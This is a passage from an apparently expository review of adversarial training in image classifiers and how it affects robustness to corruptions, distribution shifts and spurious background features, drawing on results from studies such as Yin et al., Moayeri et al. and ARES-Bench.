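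MNIST is an exception. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was much more robust to attacks than an ordinary network, but less accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 (78.2% versus 96.9%). Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network thresholding pixel values. Thresholding works against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3, but this noise moves about one in 20 black or white pixels across the threshold.

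### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) covers more kinds of corruption. It compares four networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. One network had ordinary training, one was trained on noisy images, one had adversarial training, and one used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. The table shows some of the results.

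| | Ordinary | Noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average over all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

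Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight of the 15 corruptions and lowered it on seven. It improved average accuracy but worsened mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and averages the ratios. Changes in error therefore count for more on corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. In fog, the error rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7. Under glass blur, it fell from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46. The change under glass blur is larger in percentage points but affects the mean ratio less.

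Yin et al. explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, which are gradual changes in shade. Random noise contains all frequencies equally, and blur removes fine detail, so both mainly affect high frequencies. Fog and low contrast mainly change low frequencies. If adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail, it should resist noise and blur but depend more on the gradual shading that fog disturbs.

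Several tests support this:

- When the researchers added a single wave pattern of fixed size to the images, the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest.
- With noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.
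- A filter that removed fine detail before an image reached the network had much the same effect as adversarial training. Accuracy rose under glass blur, from 56.8% to 87.7%, and fell in fog, from 90.0% to 81.9%.

The account fails one important test, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that matched the frequencies of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy on images with the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry less of a photograph's content, but not low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes to the low frequencies destroy an image's natural statistics.

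A simpler cause may also contribute. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences between pixel values, and fog and low contrast make meaningful differences small too. Ford and colleagues' results for contrast corruption are consistent with this. On the mildest corruption, the adversarially trained network was eight points less accurate than the ordinary one, about the same gap as on unaltered images. On the most severe, it was 30 points less accurate (55.3% against 85.7%).

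The average loss of accuracy on low-contrast images is uncertain because it depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The adversarially trained network scored 77.0% in both studies, but the ordinary network scored 82.3% in one and 92.2% in the other. The loss in fog was between 17 and 18 points in both studies.

### Comparisons among robust networks and within architectures

Croce and colleagues found that RobustBench networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher clean accuracy on the shifted versions CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. On CIFAR-10-C, robust networks, particularly those trained against ℓ2 attacks, often did significantly better than an ordinary network.

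The correlation comes mostly from comparing robust networks with each other. Croce and his co-authors note that the more robust networks often also have higher clean accuracy on the original images, because they were trained with more data or better methods. The extra data or better methods could raise accuracy on shifted images even if robustness had no effect. To measure the effect of adversarial training itself, one has to train the same architecture with and without it.

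Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on ImageNet in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 networks, and they used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for the adversarial training they ran themselves. The table covers two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the more modern ConvNeXt-L, and a small vision transformer, ViT-S. Each pair of figures shows accuracy with ordinary training and then with adversarial training.

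| Test images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9% → 66.1% | 84.3% → 78.1% | 74.4% → 70.2% |
| ObjectNet | 17.9% → 9.1% | 27.1% → 17.7% | 13.1% → 11.5% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 0.1% → 2.6% | 41.3% → 14.1% | 8.8% → 6.1% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 35.4% → 40.3% | 53.5% → 59.4% | 30.4% → 46.0% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 7.4% → 13.2% | 23.9% → 25.2% | 9.1% → 16.8% |
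| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0% → 21.8% | 40.1% → 45.1% | 19.9% → 29.8% |
| ImageNet-C score (corruptions) | 23.3 → 15.3 | 55.4 → 40.7 | 32.0 → 27.8 |

The ImageNet-C score is 100 minus the mean corruption error, with AlexNet, an old network, as the baseline. The ResNet-50 result on ImageNet-A is not a fair comparison, because that dataset consists of photographs selected for being misclassified by an ordinary ResNet-50.

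Liu and colleagues report results for seven convolutional networks trained both with and without adversarial training. In all seven, adversarial training lowered the scores on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C but raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-R for six of the seven. Adversarial training thus did harm when the viewpoint or image quality changed, and usually helped when the texture or artistic style changed but the outline stayed recognisable. This fits their observation that adversarially trained networks depend more on shape. Their conclusion that each architecture has an inherent tradeoff between adversarial and natural robustness is broader than these results support.

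Their overall averages also exaggerate the harm, because three of the ten test sets in each average are ordinary ImageNet images or close relatives. ResNet-50's published average falls from 34.1 to 30.2, but its average over the seven shifted sets alone falls only from 17.1 to 15.7. On those seven sets, ConvNeXt-L falls further, from 37.6 to 30.7, while ViT-S improves from 17.8 to 20.9.

More varied training data had a more consistent effect than adversarial training. Pre-training ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, raised its score on all seven shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, the score went from 41.3% to 59.8%.

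### Why an attacker can make spurious features attractive

Objects in ObjectNet appear in unusual places, so a network that recognises a class partly by its usual background will do badly. Such a background is a spurious feature because it accompanies the label in the training data but, unlike a core feature, does not determine it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training encourages networks to rely on spurious features.

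Their theory concerns linear regression, where the model predicts a number y from a list of features x with weights θ. The true y depends only on the core features, plus some noise. An attacker who can change x within a budget of ε can increase the size of the prediction error by ε‖θ‖*. The quantity ‖θ‖* depends on the attack:

- For an ℓ2 attacker, it is the Euclidean length of the list of weights.
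- For an ℓ∞ attacker, it is the sum of the absolute weights.
- For an ℓ1 attacker, whose budget limits the sum of all changes, it is the largest absolute weight.

If the features and noise are Gaussian and s² is the mean squared error without an attack, the average squared error under attack is

(1 − 2/π)s² + (√(2/π) · s + ε‖θ‖*)².

Adversarial training minimises this sum, so it accepts a somewhat larger s in exchange for a smaller ‖θ‖*.

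Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. y is the core feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and ε is 0.5. The first row below is the best predictor that uses only the core feature. The third column of figures shows the results when the two features are independent in the test data.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Error under ℓ2 attack | Error under ℓ∞ attack | Error with no attack, correlation broken |
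|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.015 |
| 0.70, 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.163 |

Spreading the weight over two features helps against an ℓ2 attacker because it reduces the length of the weight vector from 0.93 to 0.74, and the attacker has to divide the budget between the features. The drawback appears only when the correlation no longer holds, and the error is then about eleven times that of the core-only predictor.

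An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full 0.5 at once, so dividing the weight between them doesn't help. The sum of the weights rises slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95, and the predictions get worse because the spurious feature is an imperfect copy of the core one.

This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 0.083 has the same effect on the prediction as 0.25 had before. The weights then sum to only 0.78, and the error under an ℓ∞ attack falls to 0.28, below that of the core-only predictor. In this two-feature model, the spurious feature is worth using when its scale relative to the core feature exceeds one divided by their correlation, which is 1.11 here.

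Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for two core and three spurious features. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the share of squared weight on the spurious features grew with the attack budget. For ℓ∞ attacks, it grew only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they broke the correlations between the spurious features and the label, performance fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

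The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which is roughly true of an object and its background but not of an object's colour and shape. The theory also assumes unlimited data, as Moayeri et al. acknowledge, so it describes the aim of adversarial training rather than what a network learns from a finite training set.

### Backgrounds in twenty ImageNet networks

They then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones. The 20 were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, with one network of each architecture trained at each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Adversarial training had lowered their clean accuracy, which for ResNet-50 fell from 75.8% to between 54.5% and 74.1%. A fair comparison therefore has to account for the adversarially trained networks being less accurate on every kind of image.

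The researchers divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was roughly the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, but lower for adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet. They concluded that adversarial training harms accuracy under a shift only when the shift breaks spurious correlations. They reasoned that the shift in ImageNet-C doesn't break these correlations because a corruption affects the object and the background alike.

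The ARES-Bench figures are consistent with the ObjectNet result. ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet is 24% of its ImageNet accuracy with ordinary training and 14% with adversarial training. But both halves of the conclusion are uncertain. Moayeri and her colleagues left weather corruptions out of their ImageNet-C figures, including fog, the corruption on which adversarial training reduced accuracy most in the CIFAR-10 tests. ObjectNet changes the rotation of objects and the viewpoint as well as the background, so an adversarially trained network might do badly there because it cannot recognise objects in unusual positions, such as an upside-down chair.

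Two other tests isolate the effect of the background. ImageNet-9 groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes objects onto new backgrounds, which come from another picture of the same class in one version and from a random class in the other. The difference in accuracy between the two versions, called the background gap, measures how much accuracy a network loses when the background no longer matches the object.

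Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger background gap than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones did. A random background reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Waterbirds, the other dataset, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. The researchers trained only a new final layer for each network and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched test images. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between the two kinds of image than the ordinary network did. The gap grew almost steadily with the training budget.

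The evidence for ℓ2 training is strong because the effect is consistent across budgets and datasets, and it also appeared in networks of six further architectures. For ℓ∞ training, five or six networks out of ten showed it, which is about what one would expect if the training had no consistent effect. Moayeri et al. suggest that the effect of ℓ∞ training depends on the scale of the spurious features, as in their theory, but nobody has measured that scale in photographs. Their theory also does not explain why some ℓ∞-trained networks depended less on backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

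The Waterbirds result may also have a simpler cause than the one in the theory. The final layer was trained without an attacker, so nothing in its training rewarded spreading weight as a defence. Adversarial training may instead have removed fine details that distinguish one bird from another, leaving the background as the clearer signal. Either explanation fits the results of a test with added noise, in which noise on the object reduced accuracy less, relative to noise on the background, as the ℓ2 training budget increased.

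### A colour cue that makes attacks harder

Researchers have often blamed adversarial vulnerability on spurious features. If that were the whole explanation, adding a spurious feature to a dataset should make networks easier to attack. Moayeri and her colleagues found the opposite when they added one to CIFAR-10:

1. They increased every value in one colour channel by 0.25, limiting the result to 1.
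2. In most images, the first five classes became redder and the other five greener. In the rest, the colours were the other way round.
3. They varied the ratio of these two groups from 1:1, where the colour carries no information, to 19:1 or so, where it is right 95% of the time.
4. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version in the ordinary way and attacked it on test images with the same colour cue.

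Stronger cues raised clean accuracy, as expected, but they raised accuracy under attack by more. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest cues was up to four times as large under attack as on clean inputs. The same thing happened with a cue based on brightness.

The cue is hard to attack because it is large. A shift of 0.25 is about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, and its ℓ2 length is about 8, compared with a usual budget of 0.5. An attacker limited to these budgets cannot turn a red image into a green one, so it is harder to make a network confuse a red class with a green one. The attacker can still try to make the network confuse two classes of the same colour.

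A feature can therefore be both spurious and robust, as the colour cue is. The non-robust features in photographs, meanwhile, may predict labels well on any ordinary test set. Moayeri and her colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features they studied may differ from those earlier researchers blamed for vulnerability. Their experiment shows that spurious features do not always cause vulnerability, but it does not rule out that some do.

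The benefit lasts only while the cue indicates the correct class. If the test images reversed the colours, the cue would push a network that had learned it towards the wrong classes, even without an attack. Measuring robust accuracy on images with the same cue would not reveal this problem.

The researchers also tested a more natural cue, the image background. They fine-tuned adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9, once with backgrounds that matched the object's class and once with random ones, and tested each on images of the same kind. Matching backgrounds raised clean accuracy for every network, and raised accuracy under attack by even more in nearly all cases.

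### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the dependence

In Moayeri's regression model, ordinary training with unlimited data puts no weight on the spurious features, so adversarial training can only increase that weight. Ordinary image classifiers, however, already rely on backgrounds, so adversarial training could reduce that reliance. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a model in which such a reduction can happen.

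Each input has a core feature and a spurious feature, and its label is 1 or −1. The core feature is Gaussian, and its mean has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature's mean has the same sign as the label in a fraction ζ of the data and the opposite sign in the rest. Because the core feature is noisy, the spurious feature adds information, so even the best linear classifier for the training data uses it. The test data are balanced, so the spurious feature's mean matches the label's sign only half the time.

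The researchers describe how easy each feature is to classify by its separability,

m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ,

where μ is the feature's mean and Σ its covariance. For a single number with standard deviation 1, m is just the square of the mean.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the classifier does. Wang and his co-authors replace it with two stages. They first find the best classifier for the clean training data and use it to perturb every input once. They then find the best classifier for the perturbed data and compare both classifiers' accuracy on the balanced test data.

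With ℓ2 perturbations, they found no consistent improvement. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the result depended on the data:

| Training data | Effect of ℓ∞ perturbations on balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate bias | Improves for a wide range of separabilities |
| Strong bias, core feature easier to separate | Can improve |
| Strong bias, spurious feature easier to separate | Can get worse |

This is compatible with the mixed results for ℓ∞-trained ImageNet networks. Whether such a network depends more or less on backgrounds may vary with how reliable the backgrounds are in the training data and how easy they are to recognise compared with the objects.

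However, the evidence comes entirely from Gaussian features and linear classifiers. In simulations on two-dimensional synthetic data, Wang and colleagues found that standard adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave a similar pattern to the two-stage version. They have no proof for the standard version, and they did not test photographs because separability is difficult to measure or control in them.

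The theoretical effect is also very small at the paper's budget of 0.01, when the feature means range from 0.5 to 3. If both features have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious feature is right 80% of the time, solving the equations in the paper's proof gives an improvement in balanced accuracy of only about 0.002 percentage points. The theory shows that the tradeoff can reverse, but not that the reversal is large enough to matter in practice.

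### Training against corruptions instead

If errors on noisy images and errors on adversarial examples are linked, training on noisy images should also make a network harder to attack. Ford and colleagues found that it did, moderately, though adversarial training worked better. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a stronger effect on an artificial visual task with a known true class boundary. Restricting the attacker to realistic images reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise reduced them by a similar amount. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult.

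On photographs, good accuracy under corruption is a much weaker guarantee of adversarial robustness. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 99.9% of the noisy copies of every test image at σ = 0.1. By Ford's formula, the nearest error to each image is then about 0.31 away in ℓ2 distance. An attacker with the usual limit of 0.5 could therefore fool the network on every image, reducing its robust accuracy to zero. An ℓ∞ attacker might need an even smaller fraction of the usual limit, which is 8/255. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 input values, changing each by 1.4/255 is enough.

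To withstand the ℓ2 attacker, the network would have to misclassify fewer than about one in 3.5 million noisy copies. Training on noise leaves the error rate far above that. Ford and his co-authors trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15, and its accuracy was 99.9% on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. AutoAugment, which had the best average on CIFAR-10-C in Yin's comparison, still misclassified more than 20% of images with shot noise. Networks with high scores on corruption benchmarks can therefore have almost no adversarial robustness.

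A poor result in noise is more informative. Ford et al. tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testing a new defence in noise takes much less computation than searching for the worst perturbation of each image, and a failure to improve is a reason to doubt the defence's reported robustness. However, a robust network can also fail this check, as the MNIST network did despite its real robustness to small ℓ∞ perturbations.
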